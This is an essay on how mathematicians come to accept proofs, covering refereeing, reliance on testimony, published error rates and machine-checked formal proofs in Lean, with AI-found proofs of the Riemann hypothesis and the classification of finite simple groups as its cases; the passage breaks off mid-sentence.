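# What mathematicians accept as proven, and what that implies for trusting AI proofs

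## What it means for mathematicians to accept a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms or earlier theorems by steps that admit no exceptions. Once mathematicians agree that an argument is a proof, they treat its conclusion as settled and build on it, sometimes for centuries. They reach that agreement by reading the argument themselves, sending it to referees, taking the word of colleagues, watching whether later work that relies on it holds up or, increasingly, having a computer check every step.

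In November 2026 mathematicians had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood why it was true. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on the 20th, having found it with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a short note and 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, but no paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written by hand, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct. At the end of their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute,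 we don't even know why the theorem is true."

The Riemann zeta function is defined by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges when the complex number *s* has real part greater than 1, and it extends uniquely to every other complex number except 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its zeros, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part exactly 1/2. Number theorists cared about this conjecture because the zeros control how much the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value.

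### Truth, proof, publication, belief and acceptance

Asking whether mathematicians have established a result can mean asking whether the statement is true, whether someone has a valid proof of it, whether a journal has published a proof, whether experts believe the statement, or whether the community accepts it. For any two of these, one can hold without the other. Acceptance here means observable behavior by the relevant specialists, who use the result in their own work without marking it as doubtful.

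The Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematicians can believe a statement without accepting it as proven. In 2025, most number theorists believed the hypothesis was true, but nobody had a valid proof and no journal had published one. Authors who needed it therefore wrote "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" into their theorems.

Mathematicians sometimes accept false results, accept valid proofs that no journal has published, or reject proofs that a journal has published. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) collects many well-known examples. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider, and his history is unrefereed, but mathematicians know the episodes. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered that a well-known paper he had written in 1989 claimed a false result. The error had survived because mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.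 Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, but the community accepted it, and other teams wrote long accounts that filled in his arguments. A journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2021, but the community has not accepted it.

Mathematicians can even accept a result before it has a complete proof. In 1983, they announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and many relied on the classification from then on. But the proof was still missing one case, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved in 2004 in more than 1,200 pages.

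The Riemann hypothesis now has a valid proof, so it is true, but no journal has published the proof. If number theorists accept the proof, they will show it by dropping the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the day of the release, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected that if the code passed its checks, number theorists would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

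### Written proofs, formal proofs and the software that checks them

The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can show what Alpöge released and what he left out. To prove it, we write the two numbers as *m* + *m* and *n* + *n*. Their sum is (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*), which is also a number added to itself.

That is a written proof: an argument in ordinary mathematical language, with gaps that a trained reader is expected to fill. The gap here is tiny. The reader has to know that one may reorder and regroup the terms of a sum. In a formal proof every step follows a stated rule of logic, and the whole is in a language that a computer can check. The same theorem in Lean looks like this:

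```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha      -- a = m + m
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb      -- b = n + n
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩   -- a + b = (m + n) + (m + n)
```

The first two lines state that if the integers *a* and *b* are both even, then *a* + *b* is even. The next two expand the definition of evenness. The last line gives *m* + *n* as the number that, added to itself, equals *a* + *b*, and uses `omega`, a program that searches for arithmetic arguments, to do the regrouping.

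Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Lean includes a complicated program called `omega`, which may contain mistakes, but nobody needs to trust it because it only proposes a sequence of logical steps. A much smaller part of Lean, the kernel, checks whether those steps are valid. A formal proof that the kernel has accepted is called a machine-checked proof. The kernel checks the steps in the same way when an AI system has written the code.

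The word `Even` comes from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. Human reviewers vet everything before it is added. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form *r* + *r*. If someone had put a different definition under that name, the kernel would have accepted a theorem about something else. Mathlib already contained a definition of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced them. The formal statement that Alpöge's code would be checked against was therefore in place before he released anything.

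### The standard account of rigour

Almost no mathematics looks like the Lean version. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that written proofs are "often incomplete, saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps". Written proofs also often contain small mistakes, but mathematicians still count them as proofs. The usual explanation links them to formal proofs that nobody has written. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under that name, held that an author develops an argument until translating it into formal language would be "no more than an exercise of patience". The American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane called a written proof a sketch with enough detail to make the translation routine.

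In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami gives a precise form to what he calls the standard view of rigour. Its norm is that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal proof. The view also describes how mathematicians judge rigour in practice. Under what Hamami calls the conformity thesis, any proof that mathematicians judge rigorous in practice also meets the norm.

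Mac Lane's 1934 dissertation gives an idea of what "routine" might mean. He listed twenty to twenty-five rules for steps that authors usually leave out, such as replacing a term by its definition or applying a cited theorem in the only way it can apply. The proof above replaces a term by its definition when it rewrites an even number as *m* + *m*.

The standard view depends mostly on the conformity thesis, which is partly a claim about how people behave. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours suffice for any map). Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Mathematicians had judged the proof rigorous even though it had no routine translation into a formal proof. A defender of the thesis can answer that Kempe's readers did not judge properly, but then someone has to explain what proper judging involves and show that mathematicians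 do it. Hamami concludes that the standard view survives the philosophical objections better than its critics suppose, but that evidence about mathematicians' actual judgements could still count against it.

Pelc (2014) raises a different objection in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* He grants that having a formal proof would raise confidence in a theorem, but denies that the mere possibility of one can do so, because the proof might be too long to check. Let *L*(*T*) be the number of steps in the shortest formal proof of a theorem *T* from the usual axioms of set theory, and let *M* be a number of steps that no physical process could complete. Pelc calculates *M* by dividing the time left before the heat death of the universe by the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, which he takes as the least time any device could need for one step, and multiplying by the number of particles in the observable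 universe. A formal proof longer than *M* can't be checked even in principle, so it can't give anyone confidence. Pelc observed that for a deep result such as Fermat's Last Theorem, no one had ever justified any upper bound on *L*(*T*), whether a million or a quadrillion. So no one knew whether *L*(*T*) was below *M*, and anyone whose confidence rests on the unwritten formal proof needs an argument that it is.

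Pelc's own example, Fermat's Last Theorem, now has a formal proof. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had written it in eleven days, at more than thirteen million lines. One line can stand for many logical steps, but a computer got through all of them, so their number is far below *M*. Lean's axioms differ from the ones Pelc used, but he allows any system in normal use. He could still object that the proof relies on a library of earlier theorems, and that writing each of them out again at every use might make it astronomically long. But he agrees in the same paper that there would be real grounds for belief if an archive held a short formal proof of every published theorem, even if those proofs cited earlier entries by number. Mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems, is close to such an archive.

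The objection still applies to theorems that nobody has formalised, which is most of them, but it is weaker than it was. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four colour theorem, the odd-order theorem on finite groups, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs. Each success makes it more reasonable to expect that a typical accepted theorem has a formal proof of manageable size. These successes don't address Pelc's further warning that a formal proof supports the theorem without showing that the written proof it came from was sound, because whoever translated it may have fixed a mistake along the way.

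### The social process

The best-known alternative to the standard account comes from three computer scientists. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that formal proofs of program correctness would never give people the confidence that proofs give mathematicians.

1. Mathematicians do not in fact derive theorems formally. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead showed in *Principia Mathematica* that one can do it in principle, and needed three enormous volumes to get through elementary arithmetic.
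2. A written proof does not by itself justify much confidence. Kempe's stood for eleven years. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had settled the Riemann hypothesis, and the news reached *Time* magazine before the proof collapsed.
3. Confidence grows through what other mathematicians do with a result. The conference version by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis (1977) lists the stages: people read the proof, referee and review it, discuss it, put it in their own words, generalise it, use it, and connect it with other theorems.
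4. Mathematicians do this only for results that attract them, and simple statements attract them most.
5. Formal verifications of programs are long and unreadable, and they concern messy statements that interest nobody else. No one will discuss or reuse them, so one believes them blindly or not at all.

Good evidence supports the third premise. In 1964 Paul Cohen announced that he had used a method called forcing to settle two famous questions about the axioms of set theory. Very few logicians believed his proofs at first. They came to accept them without the help of any formal derivation, as others recast the method in algebraic terms, tied it to familiar ideas and found new uses for it. By 1976 half the papers in a random selection from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* made essential use of forcing.

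One example from De Millo and colleagues fits poorly with their conclusion. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group after long calculations. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had every reason to find the other's mistake, neither could. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. The story shows, as De Millo and colleagues intended, that a proof alone does not settle a question. But the social process did not find the error either, and produced only a two-to-one majority. A formal check was out of reach in the 1970s, but it is the one method that would have located the faulty step.

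The paper's conclusion about verification drew objections from the start. In a *Letter to the Editor* the same year, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, and complained that it argued against the most naive advocates of verification. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis wanted the paper left out of an anthology of classics as a polemical overreach. Lewis noted that hardware designers now use verification widely.

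In mathematics the argument is weaker still, because its premise about messy statements does not apply. The 1977 version even names the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that needs only a terse introduction. A theorem like that would interest mathematicians even if its proof were unreadable, and experts can examine the statement without reading the proof. Some experts have wanted a machine check for its own sake. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he thought might be his most important. "Better be sure it's correct," he wrote, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. He had a written proof and enough standing for others to believe it, but still thought a formal check would add something. The check succeeded in 2022.

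People could also check Alpöge's proof for themselves. Dozens rebuilt the code on their own machines, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Fukui concludes that De Millo and colleagues were right to call acceptance social but wrong about where the social process would end up, because people now argue over the formal statement, the library and the kernel, and leave the individual steps to software. That seems right about confidence in the theorem, but the old process also gave Cohen's readers a method they could use on other problems, which they could not have learned just from knowing that a kernel had accepted the proof.

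For the Riemann hypothesis, that work began after the certification, and some of it started from the formal proof itself, which the 1979 paper had described as impossible. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewrite that cut the formal proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a shorter derivation, but it too leaves out a proof of the arithmetic bound on which the argument depends.

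## Refereeing and reliance on other people's word

For most theorems, a single anonymous referee reads the proof for a journal, and other mathematicians cite the result without reading the proof. They rely on testimony, believing the result because others say they have checked it. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove point out in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010) that this reliance forms chains. Anyone who uses a published theorem depends on its referee, on the referees of the papers its proof cites, and so on.

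### What a referee does

The most detailed evidence comes from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, by the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2023). He interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and collected 120 short opinions on papers, 100 full referee reports and 50 emails. The editors talked mostly about higher-ranked journals.

At the most prestigious journals, editors consider a paper's importance before its correctness. The editor first asks several senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result would matter. If they are favourable, the editor then looks for a technical referee to check the proofs, often someone younger who still has the patience for it. Editors usually use just one technical referee because the work is so slow. Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, compared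 with two to six hours reported in other disciplines. Some had spent 50 hours on a paper, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks.

Even so, most technical referees do not read a paper line by line. They work out the outline of the argument, study the steps they would not know how to do themselves, and skip what looks routine. One mathematician described opening a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, knowing from earlier attempts that the difficulty had to be there. Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. Another interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the rest.

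This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it will predictably miss some mistakes. Authors tend to make mistakes in the steps they found obvious, and a referee with the same training will probably find many of the same steps obvious.

Referees rarely find an outright mistake. Much more often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow from what is on the page. Usually the author fills it with a few more lines, but occasionally the author can't and withdraws the paper. Sometimes the referee is not convinced but can't point to an error, and the review stalls. One editor asked several specialists for an opinion on a paper and got no replies. The editor later learned at a party that they doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

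The editors did not think that a positive report guarantees a correct paper. Some referees certify that everything is right, while others write that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced". Editors hold the author responsible for errors, but to different degrees. One assigned 100% of the responsibility to the author, while another assigned 85% to the referee. One interviewee said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Almost all the interviewees trusted a published paper more than one that its author had only posted online. Some journals reject papers that depend on unpublished results.

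The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson took a harsher view in a 2008 opinion piece, which Geist and colleagues quote. He thought most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. He said the supposed referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems okay. Nathanson often found mistakes when he read journal articles, and he called the literature unreliable.

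Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors in March 2009 and got 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered a question about proofs, six wanted the referee to check every proof in detail and five wanted the referee to check some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of middling ones. These are guesses by a handful of people, but they are informed guesses, because editors read the referees' reports.

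More encouragingly, Geist and colleagues found in the same paper that referees for a mathematics conference agreed more than referees in three other fields. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It equals 0 if referees agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Mathematics journals rarely use two referees, so the mathematics data came from a conference, which scored 0.78. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56, while two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. But these scores measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, not whether the referees were right about its proofs. Two referees who trust a famous author can agree to accept a paper without either of them checking it.

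### How well mathematicians judge a proof

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber watched eight mathematicians check arguments as a referee might. He gave them short arguments in number theory, one at a time, and asked them to think aloud while deciding whether each was valid. He presented four as students' work and four as submissions to an expository journal, including a false one he had written himself. Most participants ran out of time before seeing all eight arguments.

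In total, they read 225 assertions that could be judged valid or invalid. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. They were unsure about the remaining 77 at first, then convinced themselves that the step was valid. In 15 of these cases they constructed a small proof, in 33 they gave an informal reason, and in 19 they only tried examples. The other ten fitted no pattern. One of the assertions was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever *a* is even. A participant tried *a* = 2, got 10, and moved on. The assertion is true, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 1 and so does every power of 9, but one example does not prove it.

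None of the eight specialised in number theory, and they were not refereeing for a real journal. They still did fairly well, and on most of the arguments everyone who reached a verdict agreed. However, half could not tell whether a step was justified in a proof that the *American Mathematical Monthly* had published. They also struggled with a student's proof that went straight from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to concluding that 3 divides *n*. All eight saw that the step is correct because 3 is prime, but five rejected the proof, with some hesitation, because they did not know whether the student was entitled to leave that reason out.

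Larger studies have found both agreement and disagreement. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians about one argument in undergraduate calculus. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. They found strong consensus on proofs that used standard methods, but disagreement about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. The participants knew these two were unusual and that colleagues might judge them differently.

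Mathematicians' accounts of their own reading also need some caution. In one survey, 92% agreed that when they read a proof in a respected journal, they commonly skim it for the main ideas first. But in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded the eye movements of experts reading whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. Greiffenhagen's account of refereeing is also based largely on what people told him, although the written reports support parts of it.

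### How often published proofs are wrong

In 2013, Joseph Grcar counted errata and corrigenda, the notices in which journals publish corrections. According to Fukui, Grcar found that mathematics has a very low rate of published correction but is not notably freer of error than other fields. His count can't measure how many errors get past referees because, as Grcar stated, few errors are ever reported in this way.

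Lamport (2022) gives a more direct estimate in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*. He used the work of George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley who reviewed papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. Unlike most of its reviewers, Bergman read the papers carefully. Of the 84 papers Bergman reviewed, Lamport counted 28 with a serious error, including 11 in which a stated result was false.

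This sample is small, not random, and mostly from one field, ring theory. The error count also depends on Lamport's judgement of which errors are serious. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and got 17 errors both times, but he settled a borderline case so that the totals would match. Still, a third is a lot, and the true rate would have to be several times lower before a reader could safely take a published proof on trust. In 17 of the 28 faulty papers, though, Bergman reported an error in the proof but not a false result.

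Errors also spread from one paper to another. Among the first 51 papers, two had false theorems because their authors had relied on two other papers in the same set. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes another case, in which an error in a refereed journal led at least one later author to make further errors.

### What a passed review shows

How much should a positive report raise a reader's confidence? Let *p* be the share of submitted papers that are correct, and let *d* be the probability that a referee catches the error in an incorrect one. Assume that referees pass every correct paper. Then a share *p* of all submissions is correct and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is incorrect and passes anyway. So the probability that a paper is correct, given that it passed, is

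*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

If *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, then out of 1,000 submissions, 900 are correct and pass. Referees catch 50 of the 100 incorrect ones and let the other 50 through. A paper that passed is therefore correct with probability 900/950, or about 0.95. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either one for mathematics as a whole.

In terms of odds, the formula means that passing review multiplies a paper's odds of being correct by 1/(1 − *d*). A referee who catches half of all errors therefore doubles the odds, here from 9:1 to 18:1. Bergman's papers had odds of only 2:1 after publication. If their referees also caught half of the errors, the odds at submission were 1:1, so half of the submissions were wrong.

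A second referee would again double the odds that a proof is correct only if the errors the first referee missed were no harder for the second to find. Referees who skip the same routine-looking steps will miss the same errors, and an AI system used as a second referee would help only to the extent that it misses different errors from the first.

Small doubts add up along a chain of citations. If a theorem depends on ten earlier papers, each independently correct with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten are correct is a little under 0.6. Mathematics is more reliable than this suggests, partly because a faulty proof often has a true conclusion, and partly because papers on which many others depend get more readers than the one referee.

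### When the answer is a forecast

The formula also shows why editors may refuse to look for an error. Suppose that 1% of the claimed proofs of a famous problem are correct, and that a very careful referee would find the error in 90% of the incorrect ones. A paper that survived this review would still have only a 9% chance of being correct. After using weeks of an expert's time, the editor would still expect the paper to be wrong.

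In 2026 a number theory journal returned a paper by Fukui without a full review. The paper, about sixty pages long, was on 3 × 3 magic squares, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. It claimed to settle a well-known open problem by proving that no such square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain a subtle mistake, that few number theorists would agree to look for it, and that this paper was very unlikely to be the exception. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean with the help of AI coding agents.

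Fukui describes the reviewer's judgement as a forecast based on the record of earlier attempts rather than a finding. The forecast turned out to be right, but the reviewer did not know where the error was and would presumably have written the same letter about a correct proof from the same author.

Fukui took the advice, though he had never written any Lean. His argument was an induction on the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but not the general step. In the manuscript, he had argued that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but he needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but its value at *t* = 0 is 1, which is a square. To get Lean to accept the step, he had to write the stronger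 claim as a separate hypothesis. When he saw it stated separately, he realised that the sixty pages contained no proof of it.

Lean confirmed that the theorem would follow if the extra claim were true. It did not point out an error as a referee might, and Fukui worked out for himself where the manuscript had gone wrong. This is a single case, told by the author of the failed proof, but it shows how little information a rejection of this kind contains. Rejecting such papers unread is almost always right, but it would also turn away the rare correct proof by an unknown author.

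### An error that review caught and two that it missed

The chance that a referee catches an error varies greatly from paper to paper. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, after seven years of work in near secrecy. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) recounts that the editor of the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking every step in his part with a colleague, Luc Illusie. When they could not follow something, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent a fix. In late August, one of the replies did not satisfy them. Wiles looked more closely and found that an essential part of the argument did not work.

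According to Greiffenhagen, Katz had already sat through a course of lectures by Wiles on the proof without noticing the problem. He found it only when his job was to check each step. The repair took more than a year. Wiles recalled in an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize that he found the remedy in September 1994, after working with Katz and then with his former student Richard Taylor. Faltings (1995) wrote in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the new paper circumvented the gap rather than closing it.

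Refereeing worked very well here, but almost no other paper is refereed under such conditions. Six experts shared the work, they had strong reasons to care about the result, and mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 350 years.

Vladimir Voevodsky's papers on motivic cohomology, a part of algebraic geometry, had a different history, which he described in the slides of his lecture *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014). In 1986 Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper in the field, and soon afterwards Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The eventual repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. Voevodsky and two colleagues, one of them Suslin, found a way to avoid the lemma. Their approach relied on a paper that Voevodsky had written in 1992 and 1993.

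That paper had a false lemma of its own. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work, and none of them noticed. Voevodsky discovered the mistake himself in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne, one of the leading algebraic geometers, took notes and checked every step. He then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

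The error in Voevodsky's 1989 paper with Michael Kapranov lasted even longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the paper's main result was false. Simpson could not say where the proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been his own. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the result until the autumn of 2013.

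Other specialists were less sure of the result and in effect stopped accepting it. They no longer used it, but nobody challenged it publicly, so someone who found the paper in a library would have had no way to know about their doubts.

Voevodsky said readers missed the first error because they trusted established authors and because the argument resembled others they knew to be correct. Wiles was a trusted author too. The difference is that Katz had been asked to look for errors in Wiles's proof and had two months to do it, while the people who studied Voevodsky's paper mainly wanted to use it.

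### What justifies taking someone's word

Mathematicians sometimes have to rely on other people's word. Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces, which Frederick Almgren proved in 1,728 pages. Hales thought he would be lucky to work through the proof in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite the theorem.

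Two surveys asked mathematicians how much they rely on others. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians in top US departments online, and 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. But most respondents were early in their careers. *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs* (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) points out that only 28% were faculty members and more than half had never refereed a paper.

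Dreher and Heinze therefore surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany. Most of those who gave their position were full professors, and at least 191 had refereed three or more papers. The mathematicians rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed with various reasons for assuming in their own work that a theorem is valid. Having checked the proof step by step scored highest by a clear margin. Three other reasons got middling scores: enough other mathematicians had checked the proof, they had partly checked it themselves, or a refereed journal had published it. Journal publication scored lowest of these three.

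Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The people who had never refereed, of whom there were only seven, trusted journals about one standard deviation more than experienced referees did. A minority of respondents rejected every reason except their own step-by-step check. The rest split almost evenly between people who relied more on partial checks of their own and people who relied more on journals. These are self-reports, so they may exaggerate how much people check. But they fit what the editors told Greiffenhagen, and they suggest that people who know more about refereeing trust it less.

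Philosophers disagree about when we are entitled to believe what others tell us. Anti-reductionists hold that we may accept what someone says unless we have a reason to doubt it. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. The anti-reductionist rule may be adequate when we ask someone the time, but it seems too generous for research papers if close to a third of them contain a serious error, so we need positive reasons to trust them.

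The author's reputation is one such reason. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study treated it as a fairly specific track record, since referees look harder when a known author moves into a new area, and harder still when the author is a recent PhD. A record of papers that have held up is real evidence, but the referee has often used it already. If a referee read less carefully because the author was well known, a reader who trusts the paper for both the author's name and the journal's approval counts the same evidence twice.

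Mathematicians also have an incentive to be right, since a serious error can damage their reputation. This incentive seems to work best on authors. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that authors find most of the errors in their own papers, and one had withdrawn a paper from *Inventiones* at the page-proof stage after finding a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Referees have less at stake, since authors don't know who they are and a careless report may have no consequences. An editor who has already held a paper for a long time will sometimes publish it based on a sketchy report.

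The editors found later use the most convincing reason to trust a paper. In their experience, mistakes usually come to light when someone tries to apply a result or prove it another way, so confidence grows as more people build on a paper without running into problems. If nobody uses a paper, its age is no reason to trust it more. One editor's doctoral student presented a finished result at the blackboard, and the editor saw that it could not be true. The student's own calculations were right, but he had relied on a published paper that was wrong.

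But using a theorem tests its statement much more than its proof. Someone who builds on a false statement may eventually derive something absurd, as that student did. If the statement is true and only the proof is wrong, everything derived from it will also be true, and no contradiction will appear. The same holds if the statement is false but people only need a weaker version that is true. Voevodsky's lemma was such a case. All its applications survived the correction, so six or seven years of successful use had given no sign that anything was wrong.

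## Long proofs that no single person has checked

No one has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote it over several decades, and it fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Other mathematicians have relied on it since the early 1980s. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a machine-checked version, so we can now compare mathematicians' earlier confidence with the results of a complete check.

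### What the classification states

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A cube, for example, has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one after another always amounts to one of the 24, and every rotation has a reverse. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the complete list of finite simple groups:

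- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular pentagon
- the alternating groups, which consist of the even rearrangements of five or more objects
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, built over finite number systems
- 26 sporadic groups that belong to none of these families, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

Much of the difficulty lies in proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete. In 1954 Richard Brauer emphasised a strategy for identifying a simple group by studying the centralizers of its involutions. An involution is an element that cancels out when applied twice, and its centralizer consists of all the elements that commute with it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Every finite group with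 an even number of elements contains an involution, so Brauer's strategy applies to all the non-cyclic simple groups. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein laid out a 16-step programme for completing the classification.

Group theorists assumed that the list was incomplete and considered the smallest missing group. All smaller simple groups would then be on the list, which greatly limits the possible structure of the missing group's centralizers. They divided the possibilities into cases and ruled them out one at a time. Different people handled different cases, with their own notation and background assumptions, and published them in papers that cited one another. Nobody had to write the whole argument down in one place, and for a long time nobody did. Scientific American gives its length as 15,000 pages but adds that some put it closer to 10,000.

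### An announcement 21 years early

When Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, the case of the quasithin groups was still open. Roughly speaking, these groups resemble small groups of matrices over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Gorenstein believed that a manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason settled the case, but it was incomplete and Mason never published it. Aschbacher and Smith proved this case in 2004, in 1,221 pages. Mathematicians made a further correction in 2008, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

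So for 21 years, as far as anyone had proved, there could have been a 27th sporadic group or a whole new family. Group theorists used the theorem anyway. In 1983 Peter Cameron, Cheryl Praeger, Jan Saxl and Gary Seitz used it to prove a conjecture about permutation groups that Charles Sims had made in the 1960s. Many authors mentioned when a result depended on the classification, so readers knew where a problem might come from. But unlike number theorists who assumed the Riemann hypothesis, they did not usually present such results as conditional.

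Some of the people who had built the proof were less comfortable with the state it was in. In the 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof that would give the whole argument in a single series of books. They now knew the final list, so they could prove the results in a sensible order and drop work that had turned out to be unnecessary. They expected to need about 5,000 pages. Thomas, in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, describes the team as part way through, and Fukui notes that they were still writing in November 2026. Meanwhile, Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published a 350-page overview of the original proof.

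A rewrite by a small team is a better check than refereeing hundreds of papers separately, because the same people see how the parts fit together. But many of the team members had also worked on the first version. They planned to use Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin case, so they would have inherited any mistakes in them.

### The machine-checked version

One participant in a Lean community (2024) discussion thought it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, because the proof is so long, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. By August 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise four of the theorems the classification depends on, including Feit and Thompson's, in about 994,000 lines of Lean. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) quotes a team member as saying that a complete formalisation was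 still a huge distance away.

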